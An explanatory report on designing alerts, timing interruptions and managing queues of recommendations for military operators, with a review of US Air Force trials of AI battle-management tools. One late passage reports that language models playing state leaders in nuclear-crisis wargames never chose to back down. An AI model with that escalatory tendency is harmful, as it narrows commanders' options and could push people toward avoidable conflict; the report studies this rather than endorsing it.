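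Industry defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, and this definition is at least as useful as the targets. By that definition, a message that an airliner has changed course slightly belongs on the map or in a log, unless the officer has to act on it.

### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the most experience with alerts on a large scale. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that the drug interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of these alerts.

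Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts in outpatient care and found that clinicians had overridden just over half. Reviewers judged 53 per cent of the overrides they checked to be appropriate, but that share ranged from 92 per cent for allergy alerts to 12 per cent for advice about patients with weak kidneys. A hospital that knew only the override rate might have removed both kinds of alert, although clinicians were usually wrong to override the kidney alerts.

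In the records of 112 primary-care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians were about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit. They were even less likely to accept one when more of the reminders were repeats. But they did not become steadily less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, although the usual name for the problem, alert fatigue, suggests that they would. These are correlations, and patients who trigger many reminders may also be harder to treat. If the pattern is causal, though, removing repeats would do more good than periodically redesigning the alerts.

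The best-known failure of an AI alert was a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the threshold studied, the model would have alerted staff in 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of those alerts would have been right. It missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, but they made up only 7 per cent of the sepsis cases.

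The figure of 183 patients is the most useful in the study, because an alert can only help if it gives people information they haven't already acted on. A warning to the watch officer about an aircraft she has just called on the radio counts as a correct alert but doesn't help her. Epic has since overhauled the model.

A more recent trial shows that a simple alert can save lives. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 60,000 patients in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals, where an alert was introduced at randomly assigned times. The alert used a basic score for breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness instead of machine learning. After statistical adjustment, patients were 15 per cent less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 23 per cent). Unlike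 Wong and colleagues' study of how well a model predicted sepsis, this trial measured what happened to patients once staff could respond. A navy that tests only the accuracy of its alerts could overestimate or underestimate how much they help.

### Grading, ranking, grouping and suppressing alerts

If the navy keeps the low threshold, it can still make the alerts easier to handle by grading them. The aid could give an urgent alert when an aircraft's score passes the higher threshold, and a quieter one when the score passes only the low threshold. On the earlier figures, 94 of 194 urgent alerts would be true, compared with 5 of 904 quiet ones. The officer could respond to every urgent alert at once and look at the quiet ones when she had time. But she might learn, correctly, that quiet alerts are almost always false and stop looking at them, and she would then miss the five attackers in a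 hundred that set off only a quiet alert.

Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared drug-interaction alerts at two American hospitals. One graded its alerts by severity, and clinicians there accepted 29 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent at the other hospital, which showed all alerts in the same way. Clinicians at the first hospital accepted all the most severe alerts, compared with 34 per cent at the other, but they had to, because the software would not let them order both drugs.

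Blocking people's actions in this way has its own risks. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe a particular antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin. The desired response rose from 14 to 57 per cent, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for treatment they needed. An aid that blocked the officer from firing on an aircraft labelled "airliner" could cause similar harm if the label was wrong.

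There is weaker evidence for grading alerts by likelihood than by severity. In one of Schuler's experiments, people who knew how likely an alert was to be true adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience.

Ranking puts the most important alerts at the top of a list. If the officer had time to check only 194 of the 1,098 alerts in the example, she would find 94 attackers by working down from the highest score, but only 17 or 18 by checking in random order. However, the aid may give an unfamiliar kind of attacker a low score, and she might never get far enough down the list to check it. The order should also take account of harm, because a list ordered by likelihood alone would put a 60 per cent chance of a navigation error above a 5 per cent chance of a missile.

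Grouping combines alerts that have the same cause. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a common fault in which one problem triggers separate alarms for its cause and its effects, all with similar priority. If a radar feed fails, the officer needs one alert about the radar, not forty about aircraft with outdated positions. But one of those forty aircraft may have disappeared from the screen for a different reason, such as diving below radar coverage, and the group would hide that alert. The aid should group only alerts that the shared cause fully explains.

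Suppression stops an alert from sounding at all, and it can remove a great deal of noise. On a cardiac ward in Boston, staff turned some minor heart-monitor alarms into silent messages and upgraded others so that a nurse had to respond (Whalen and colleagues, 2014). Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, and the ward reported no harm to patients as a result. This before-and-after comparison covered only one ward, so it could easily have missed a rare disaster.

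In 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 flew into a hill on its approach to the airport on Guam, and 228 people died. The FAA had a system there to warn controllers when an aircraft was too low, but had switched it off over most of its range because of nuisance alerts. US investigators calculated that the system would otherwise have warned the controller about a minute before the crash, and they listed the decision to switch it off as a contributing factor.

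Industrial systems limit this risk through shelving, which silences an alarm for a fixed time. The alarm can then sound again, so an operator who shelves it during a busy hour doesn't have to remember to restore it. For permanent changes, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests applying the new rules to the past month's or year's alarms to see how many would have remained. A navy could do the same with recorded patrols, but those would contain few attacks, if any, so it would have to add simulated ones to find out how many more attacks the aid would miss under the new rules.

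## How should messages be timed so that the operator can keep up?

A correct and important message can still do harm if it arrives at the wrong moment. Suppose the watch officer is halfway through a radio warning to one aircraft when her aid recommends a response to another. If she turns to the recommendation, she will have to find her place in the warning afterwards, and every aircraft on her screen will have moved.

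### What an interruption costs

Researchers measure part of the disruption as the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action on the earlier task. This lag is often short. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, had 62 students defend a simulated ship and sometimes blanked their screens for 24 seconds to ask them questions. Students with an ordinary display acted again after about two seconds, but they took longer over each decision for the next 20 seconds, and some effects lasted up to a minute.

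In *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2007) also found, across more than 13,000 interruptions, that people were slower for about their first ten responses, or 15 seconds, after they resumed a task. Altmann and Trafton think this is because people retrieve the context of a task from memory piece by piece.

Some interruptions only slow people down. Williams and Drew interrupted people with arithmetic while they searched chest scans for signs of lung cancer. The searches took longer, but their accuracy and thoroughness did not change. However, a scan doesn't change during an interruption, and the person reading it can go over it again.

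The danger is greater when someone has to remember an unfinished step. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew who were going through a checklist before leaving Detroit when an air traffic controller called with new taxi instructions and a wind warning. They never returned to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed. The watch officer could similarly forget to finish her radio warning, so her display should mark it as unfinished until she completes or cancels it.

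### Four ways to interrupt

McFarlane distinguishes four ways for a computer to interrupt someone. It can deliver a message immediately, announce it and let the person choose when to open it (negotiated), hold it until software estimates that the moment is right (mediated), or deliver messages at set times (scheduled).

McFarlane compared them in an experiment with 36 people, mostly engineering students. They played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building, and each diplomat had to bounce three times to reach safety. Meanwhile, 80 small matching puzzles arrived in each round of four and a half minutes. The puzzles hid the game while it kept running. McFarlane modelled the two tasks partly on the job of the sailor who supervises identification on an Aegis warship.

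| Method | How puzzles arrived | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once | Fastest answers, few left undone | Most switching between tasks, most keying errors, more wrong answers |
| Negotiated | A brief flash, then the player chose when to start | Most diplomats saved | Slow answers, more puzzles left undone |
| Mediated | When few diplomats were in the air | Few wasted moves, few puzzles left undone | Saved no more diplomats than the immediate method |
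| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Least switching | Fewest diplomats saved, slow answers |

McFarlane recommends the negotiated method unless small delays matter a great deal, and the immediate method when they do. Following this advice, a missile warning would take over the watch officer's screen at once, while a routine recommendation would appear as a quiet marker that she could open after finishing her call.

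He calls his guidelines tentative because the tasks were unrelated to each other and this was not a field study. The speed of the game may also have worsened the results for the scheduled method, since about seven puzzles built up between deliveries and a diplomat needed all three bounces within 14 seconds. Delivering routine messages every fifteen minutes might do much less harm to a staff officer writing a plan.

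Seventeen of the 36 participants preferred the negotiated method, but nine ranked it third or last. Some players could keep track of the hidden game and solve a puzzle between bounces. Others let the puzzles pile up, then worked through them all without seeing new diplomats fall. An officer who lets her aid's recommendations pile up may likewise clear the whole list without looking at the map.

### Interrupt now or wait?

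The computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft proposed a rule for deciding when software should interrupt, which they developed mainly for office work such as email. The software compares the expected cost of interrupting with the expected cost of delay. If C_now is the cost of interrupting now, C_later the cost of interrupting at the next convenient moment, and D the cost of waiting until then, the software should interrupt now when

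D > C_now − C_later

Suppose the officer is giving a warning over the radio, and the call will end in 20 seconds. Interrupting her would add 30 seconds of work because she would have to repeat the warning, while a message after the call would add only five, so waiting saves her 25 seconds of work. If the message is that an airliner is running late, the aid should wait because the delay does no harm. But if a missile will hit the ship in 30 seconds, waiting would use up two thirds of the time she has to respond.

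The aid often has to estimate whether she is busy. If it estimates a 70 per cent chance that she is on a call, the expected time lost by interrupting now is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 5 = 22.5 seconds. It also needs a limit on how long it may hold a message, because a busy officer may not have a convenient moment for an hour.

A natural time to interrupt is the end of a subtask, such as when the operator has just finished a call or entered a label. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) cites several studies of this timing and describes research on mission control in which team members listened to open radio circuits and waited for a lull before they spoke. In McFarlane's experiment, people played best with whichever method they thought had interrupted them at the easiest moments. But they may have thought the moments were easy because they were playing well, and they saved no more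 diplomats with the version that waited for quieter moments than with the one that never waited.

An aid can detect some natural breaks directly, because the officer's console records when she releases the radio switch or closes a window. If the aid must interrupt her sooner, a short warning may help by giving her time to finish a sentence. McFarlane cites earlier experiments in which such warnings were useful.

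### Catching up on what changed

Good timing doesn't help an officer notice what happened while she was looking elsewhere. Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* describes two experiments on this problem. In the first, people watched a simulated airspace with 13 or 40 aircraft and had to identify the most threatening changes, sometimes after a minute of mental arithmetic. Those whose map showed only the current situation correctly identified 34 per cent of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence fell by 26 per cent after they tried the task.

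A written list of changes beside the map improved performance, but adding red circles around the aircraft that had changed did not improve it further. The circles cluttered the map and all looked the same. The best display was CHEX (Change History Explicit), a list in which selecting a change highlighted the aircraft on the map. With 40 aircraft on the screen, operators using CHEX identified changes 80 per cent faster than with the map alone and 40 per cent faster than with the circles.

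In the second experiment, funded by the US Navy's research office, St. John, Smallman and Manes tested an obvious alternative by letting some participants replay what they had missed at 20 times normal speed (*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*). The 35 participants each watched about 50 aircraft and were interrupted for 30 seconds or two minutes at a time.

| Display | Changes detected |
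|---|---|
| Map only | 60% |
| Map and replay | 60% |
| Map and replay, with changes marked during the replay | Nearly 80% |
| Map and CHEX list | 100% |

People with CHEX reported changes 57 per cent faster than people with only the map. The basic replay made people slower, yet they used it more than 30 times in each 15-minute scenario, and just as often in the last as in the first. Designers therefore can't judge a recovery display by how often operators use it.

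These results probably overstate the benefits of CHEX. Only seven people used each display, and the software always detected the changes that counted as significant. A real aid would miss some and list others that didn't matter.

Hodgetts and colleagues found that a similar list could slow people down. Their students had to classify aircraft, judge how soon each threat would arrive and fire missiles at the same time. After an interruption, students with a change list took 2.6 seconds to act, compared with 2.1 seconds for those without one, and they reported a higher workload. Students with a timeline of approaching aircraft took even longer, 3.0 seconds, and defended the ship less well.

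The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Hodgetts and colleagues' students never had more than ten aircraft on the screen, and the researchers made sure none turned hostile during an interruption or for 20 seconds afterwards. There were therefore no new threats for the list to show, and students spent only 5 per cent of the first 40 seconds looking at it. A watch officer with forty aircraft on the screen has more to gain from such a list. It should probably appear when she returns from an interruption and show only changes that could alter a decision, such as an aircraft that has turned towards the ship, but neither experiment tested this.

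### When recommendations form a queue

Even well-timed recommendations will pile up if they arrive faster than the officer can check them. They can also pile up when she has enough time on average. Suppose each recommendation takes her three minutes to check, and 15 arrive an hour at random times. Checking takes up 75 per cent of her time, but several recommendations will sometimes arrive close together, and she can't check them in advance during a quiet spell.

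In the simplest queueing model, if recommendations arrive at an average rate λ and she can check them at a rate μ, the average time from a recommendation's arrival to the end of its check is

1 / (μ − λ)

With μ = 20 and λ = 15, that is a fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes. The check takes three minutes, and the other nine are spent waiting.

| Recommendations per hour | Average check | Share of her time | Average time to clear | Share that take over 10 minutes |
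|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 minutes | 75% | 12 minutes | 43% |
| 18 | 3 minutes | 90% | 30 minutes | 72% |
| 19 | 3 minutes | 95% | 60 minutes | 85% |
| 18 | 1 minute | 30% | 1.4 minutes | 0.1% |

Going from 15 to 18 recommendations an hour increases her work by a fifth but more than doubles the delay. At 20 an hour she would have no slack, and the average delay would keep growing. The advice also gets worse with delay, since an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 240 nautical miles in half an hour. The aid must therefore keep updating each waiting recommendation or withdraw it.

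The model assumes that recommendations arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that many checks are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that one officer takes recommendations in order, never abandons one, has no other work and keeps the same pace however long the queue gets.

Some of these assumptions exaggerate the delay. If every check took exactly three minutes, the average delay at 18 an hour would be 16.5 minutes instead of 30. The averages also assume the queue has been running for many hours, so an officer who starts with an empty list would not be that far behind after one busy hour.

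Other assumptions make the delay look too small, because attacks tend to come in clusters and the officer has other work. If radio calls and the captain's questions take a quarter of her time, 15 recommendations an hour use up the rest. If she has no other work but loses ten seconds finding her place after each check, 18 recommendations an hour occupy 95 per cent of her time, and each takes an average of 63 minutes to clear.

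An experiment on supervising missiles in flight also suggests that performance can fall sharply beyond a certain load. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived quickly or slowly. That limit applies to one task and one display, so a navy would need to measure the limit for its own tasks and displays.

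### What happens to a one-minute check

Cutting the check from three minutes to one removes the queue almost entirely. The check is just as thorough if the aid saves those two minutes by opening the right radar record for the officer, but if she saves them by skipping the record, she is no longer doing most of the check.

Suppose 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. At 18 recommendations an hour, that is about 11 errors in a twelve-hour watch. A three-minute check that catches 80 per cent of them would let about two through, while a hurried one-minute check that catches 30 per cent would let through between seven and eight. The hurried check would look like a great improvement to a commander who looks only at the queue, because clearing times would fall from half an hour to less than a minute and a half.

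The officer can spend more time on some recommendations than on others. If three of the 18 recommendations each hour propose firing, and she checks those for three minutes each and the rest for one minute each, checking takes up 40 per cent of her time and the average delay is about two and a half minutes. This works only if the recommendations that get the shorter check really are low-stakes. A recommendation to ignore an aircraft looks harmless, but following it could be the worst mistake of the watch if that aircraft is about to attack.

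### One target every 86 seconds

The Washington Institute cites a report that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their strikes on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target.

Many people may have reviewed targets at the same time. The table shows how many reviewers would have been needed on duty around the clock to review 1,000 targets in one day, if each spent 75 per cent of their time reviewing.

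| Review time per target | Total review time | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50 hours | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 19 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 56 |

Staffs may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. If they had spread the hour-long reviews over the previous month, two reviewers on duty at any time would have been enough. But the number of strikes leaves out the targets that reviewers rejected. If they rejected one in three, they had to review 1,500 to approve 1,000. Several people may also have had to approve the same target in turn.

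Advance preparation doesn't help with targets that appear during the fighting, such as mobile missile launchers, so the risk of a queue is greatest for them. More than 13,000 targets in 38 days is about one every four minutes, but that total doesn't show how many were new.

### Aids that adapt to workload

An aid could also change its behaviour when the operator is overloaded. According to Cummings and colleagues, such adaptive automation can respond to events in the task, a model's prediction of the operator's performance, her actual performance or physical signs of strain. They cite experiments in which it improved performance and situation awareness and reduced workload.

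Each trigger has drawbacks. An aid that takes on more work whenever a bombing run begins may respond badly to an event its designers didn't foresee, and some operators may not need the help. In the mid-2000s, Cummings and colleagues judged that physical measurements weren't ready for operational use because the readings were noisy and varied greatly between people. Sensors may have improved since, but a navy would still have to show that they work for its own crews on a long watch.

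The length of the queue is a much simpler signal. The aid already records how many recommendations the officer hasn't checked and how long the oldest has waited. When the queue grows, the aid could hold back routine messages. It should not start making the decisions itself, because she would then lose control at the busiest and possibly most dangerous time. McFarlane also notes that software that manages someone's interruptions creates the new task of supervising that software. The officer would need to see that the aid was holding messages and be able to open them.

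The operator could instead decide when the aid should do more, but she would have to notice that she was overloaded, which people are not always good at. *Emerging perspectives on distraction and task interruptions* (2025), a journal editorial, lists awareness of one's own distraction among the factors in recent research.

An assistant may not reduce workload. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues report a NASA simulation in which ten licensed drone pilots each supervised four drones mapping a wildfire. In half the trials, an assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, sent a message when the risk changed and recommended responses such as landing all the drones. Pilots could type "why" to ask for the reasons. The assistant did not significantly change the pilots' performance, workload,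 situation awareness or trust, although they tended to prefer having it.

The simulation was a weak test of whether an assistant helps a busy operator, because these pilots rated time pressure below 2 out of 7 on average. The assistant had little workload to remove, and a sample of ten could easily miss a modest benefit. Still, the pilots' preference for the assistant isn't evidence that it saved them work. A navy should test an aid at the message rates it expects in combat.

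### When there is too much to check

If 24 recommendations arrive each hour and each takes three minutes to check, the officer has 72 minutes of work for every 60 minutes on watch. The backlog grows by four recommendations an hour, and after six hours she is 72 minutes behind. Better timing can't solve this, so someone has to reduce the work, share it or accept unchecked advice.

Filtering reduces the number of recommendations the operator sees but, like raising the alert threshold, risks hiding a real threat. Sorting recommendations by urgency is less drastic. If 18 arrived an hour and the three most urgent went to the front of the queue, those three would clear in about six minutes on average, while the other fifteen would take about 35 minutes instead of 30. To sort them this way, the aid would have to recognise which three were urgent.

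Batching recommendations lets the operator switch tasks less often, but by itself it doesn't shorten her checks. It helps more when several recommendations rest on the same evidence. If six of them depend on one radar feed, she can check the feed once and then look at what is different about each aircraft. The batch must not include anything that will expire before she opens it.

With a second officer, the team could keep up with the 24 recommendations an hour. If each officer had a separate list of 12, a recommendation would take an average of 7.5 minutes to clear. With one shared list, the average would be about 4.7 minutes, because neither officer would sit idle while the other had a queue. Officers sharing a list would need to see which aircraft the other was working on. A small ship may have no second officer to spare.

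An attacking force can slow down. If its staff can properly check 15 proposed strikes an hour, the commander can limit the aid to that number, though some targets may escape. When a ship is under missile attack, the enemy sets the pace, so the captain has to decide beforehand which responses the crew may take without a full check and how many people will be on watch. In either case, the commander needs to see the backlog as well as the recommendations. A line such as "11 unchecked, oldest 26 minutes" would show him, before he asked his staff to go faster, that they had fallen behind.

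## What have trials of current AI in command work shown?

Much of the evidence so far comes from studies of students, members of the public and older kinds of automation. But the US Air Force has tested newer AI tools with its own air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. It calls each two-week trial a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At an unclassified site in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for one part of the battle managers' job, and battle managers try them in simulated combat. The Air Force held three of these trials in 2025. In May 2026 it combined the three kinds of tool in a larger trial called MASH (the M stands for "multi").

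| Trial | What the tools had to do | Who took part | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Suggest possible and permissible actions | Five software teams; US and Canadian battle managers | Decision time cut seven-fold |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Rank the weapons available for a target | Seven software teams; US battle managers | 30 times as many options as people produced |
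| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce courses of action | Seven software teams; US, Canadian and British operators | Best tool's plans 97% viable, people's 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Seven software teams; US Air Force and Space Force operators | Faster decisions, but no measured figures |

### Faster options, some of them wrong

In DASH 1, battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then through similar ones with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The tools also produced three times as many valid solutions as people did, with a similar error rate. Because everyone did the run without the tools first, practice may account for some of the improvement, though hardly for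 all of it.

DASH 2 tested AI tools that help operators choose a weapon for a target. DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of the trial, says in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the operator received a ranked list, often with reasons for the ranking. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the tools made recommendations sixteen times faster than people. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

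Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the trials, described a much larger difference. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. The tools were about 120 times faster by his figures, so he and Ohlund were probably measuring different things.

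Claude also said that some of the options would not have worked. He gave the example of a tool that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Ohlund said that the tools' error rates were similar to people's, and that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. A single correction to the software would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

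At 70 per cent, a list of ten contains three bad options on average. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones. To reject the infrared weapon, an operator must know how it finds its target and what the weather is like there. An aid could make this check easier by showing "needs clear sky" beside the weapon and the forecast beside the target. It should always show both, because an aid that hasn't taken the weather into account can't warn the operator that the weapon is unsuitable for it.

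### 97 per cent against 48

In DASH 3, people and AI tools drew up courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the tools took under a minute and people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people. Richards and Arrington say this rating reflected whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces.

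Ohlund described the experiment's conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had an hour to solve the problems and had to work with unclassified substitutes for the networks and performance data they normally used.

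People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company that made the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material so that its software could use them. The figure of under a minute doesn't appear to include that work. In wartime, someone would have to repeat it whenever information arrived in a new format.

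These conditions favoured the software, but some of them are realistic. In a crisis, a tired staff may well have an hour to work through 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and a tool that retains all of it would be very useful. The trial doesn't show how the tool would compare with specialists working on familiar problems with their own systems.

The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent describes people in general. Judging a tool by the score that made it the winner exaggerates how good it is. If all seven tools produced valid plans 90 per cent of the time, and assessors scored 30 plans from each, the best would score about 97 per cent on average through luck alone. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans it assessed. Luck can't explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48, but a navy that bought the winning tool might find that it produces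 valid plans less than 97 per cent of the time.

DASH 3 may also have missed the kind of error Claude described. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Unless they also added cloud over the targets, a plan that relied on an infrared weapon could have counted as valid.

Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which DVIDS defines as incorrect or irrelevant output. But Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

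### Joining the tools together

In MASH, the first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and the third added the support needed to carry it out. Different companies built the three tools, and Air Force Research Laboratory software passed data between them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

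Errors can build up in such a chain, just as uncertainty does, and early ones may be hard for the operator to see. If the first tool recommends attacking a radar that the commander wanted to jam, the other two may still produce a workable attack. To notice the mistake, the operator needs to see what the first tool chose and what it ruled out.

Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that operators used the same interface whichever company's software was running behind it. That should make the tools easier to learn. But if one company's tool is much less reliable than another's, operators who can't tell which one is running could trust both equally.

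The Air Force was still analysing the data when Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends resembled those of the previous trials. The most specific result comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier but could complete five or six in that time with the tool. By then the team had also had a week's practice, and the developers had been changing the tools in response to its feedback.

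### Did the operators decide better?

Nearly all of the published figures on quality describe the software's output. For DASH 1, the Air Force reports how fast battle managers decided with the tools, but its counts of valid solutions and errors are for the tools alone. DASH 2 ended with a comparison between aided and unaided teams. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that this comparison measured speed, quantity and quality, but the figures it then gives are again for the tools' recommendations. The DASH 3 figures compare plans made by software with plans made by people. None of these figures shows how often an operator using a tool chose a valid plan.

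That matters because a staff needs only one valid plan, provided it can recognise which plan is valid. If a team draws up three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being valid, at least one will be valid 86 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a team that misunderstands the problem may get all three wrong. A tool that offers ten plans, each with a 70 per cent chance of being valid, will almost always include a valid one. But an operator who can't tell which plans are valid, and gets no help from the ranking, will still choose an invalid one 30 per cent of the time.

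The Air Force has not reported how many of the bad options operators caught, or whether operators could explain why the good ones would work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told DVIDS that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Somebody still has to find and fix the other 20 per cent. If that takes ten minutes, the operator saves a good deal of the original 19 minutes, but far less than the headline figure.

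Nguyen began as a sceptic and said her trust had increased. The increase may have been justified, but her trust would also have grown if she had missed the tool's mistakes. Most of the operators' comments also come from Air Force press releases, which are unlikely to quote people who disliked the tools.

The Air Force may already have some of the missing evidence, because its human-factors research unit, the 711th Human Performance Wing, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. A further DASH took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. In the article, Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who helps to lead the trials, as saying the event showed that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but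 gives no measurements.

Frost also told the Dayton Daily News that such teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". There is some reason to doubt this prediction, because Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where the AI was the stronger partner. If the best DASH 3 tool really is twice as good as the people using it, they could easily make its plans worse.

### How officers respond to AI advice

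In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested how 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries used military advice from AI. Participants tried to identify aircraft, which is close to the watch officer's task. They gave an answer, received advice from a human or AI source, and could then change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn couldn't randomly assign past experience, so a related factor, such as education, may explain part of the pattern. Even so, a short course like the Army's eight-hour Maven training could leave soldiers who were wary of AI knowing just enough to trust it too much.

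Unlike members of the public, officers have military training and answer to a commander. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges. In *AI and the future of warfare* (2023), he reports that officers may support adopting AI-enabled weapons they don't trust. His work also suggests their trust depends partly on how much human oversight there is.

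An officer who doesn't trust an aid may therefore use it anyway, because her service has adopted it or because she expects the enemy to have one. Distrust also sometimes leads operators to reject an aid. The War Zone describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot turned off his AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Lushenko's surveys measure what officers think of AI weapons, which helps a service decide what to buy, but they can't show whether the same officers would notice an infrared weapon assigned to a cloudy target.

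### Language models in planning and wargames

A small Brazilian study tested language models on a more modest task, finding answers in a military manual. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant that runs on a laptop without an internet connection, so analysts can use it with classified material. It searches the manual for relevant passages and gives a language model the best five to answer from. Each answer cites its source, which the analyst can open.

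Four Brazilian Air Force image analysts took a ten-question test on the manual's technical material. They scored 8 out of 10 and took 26.5 minutes on average. The AI system also scored 8 and took 7.1 minutes. With only ten questions, the system's score is consistent with a true accuracy from about 44 to 97 per cent.

The analysts did not use the assistant, so the study doesn't show whether it would help them. Dantas and colleagues call the study a pilot and plan to test analysts working with the assistant later. The more useful result may be that analysts rated the mental demand of writing a target report by hand at 6 out of 7, which gives the later study a baseline.

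The assistant also lets analysts change how it communicates. When a reviewer asked for target descriptions as numbered lists, the system added the comment to its instructions and was using the new layout within two replies. This could help operators get answers in a form they can read quickly. Treating comments on substance the same way would be risky, because one analyst's mistaken correction could affect every later answer.

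Wargames give language models a much harder task. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. No model ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure. The models made the decisions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what they would recommend to a commander or whether the commander would agree. But a planning tool with the same tendency could offer ten options, none of which involves backing down. All ten might pass the DASH test for viability even if they were terrible ideas.

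### Faster warnings to aircrew

The most impressive claim from real operations concerns an AI tool that got threat warnings to aircrews within seconds during the campaign against Iran. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". According to *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), it converts Top Secret threat intelligence to the lower Secret level and sends it to cockpits and drone control stations.

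Conley leads the command whose specialists built the tool, and he was speaking to a committee that helps set the military's budget. He said his command has data on the aircraft saved, but it has not published the data. Counting an aircraft as saved requires judging that it would have met the threat without the warning and that the crew would not have learned of the threat in another way.

The claim about speed is still plausible and important. An aircraft flying at 200 knots covers 67 to 100 nautical miles in the 20 to 30 minutes that a warning used to take, so the warning could arrive after the aircraft had reached the missile site. The tool also leaves the crew to decide how to respond, which is the kind of help the National Academies committee favours.

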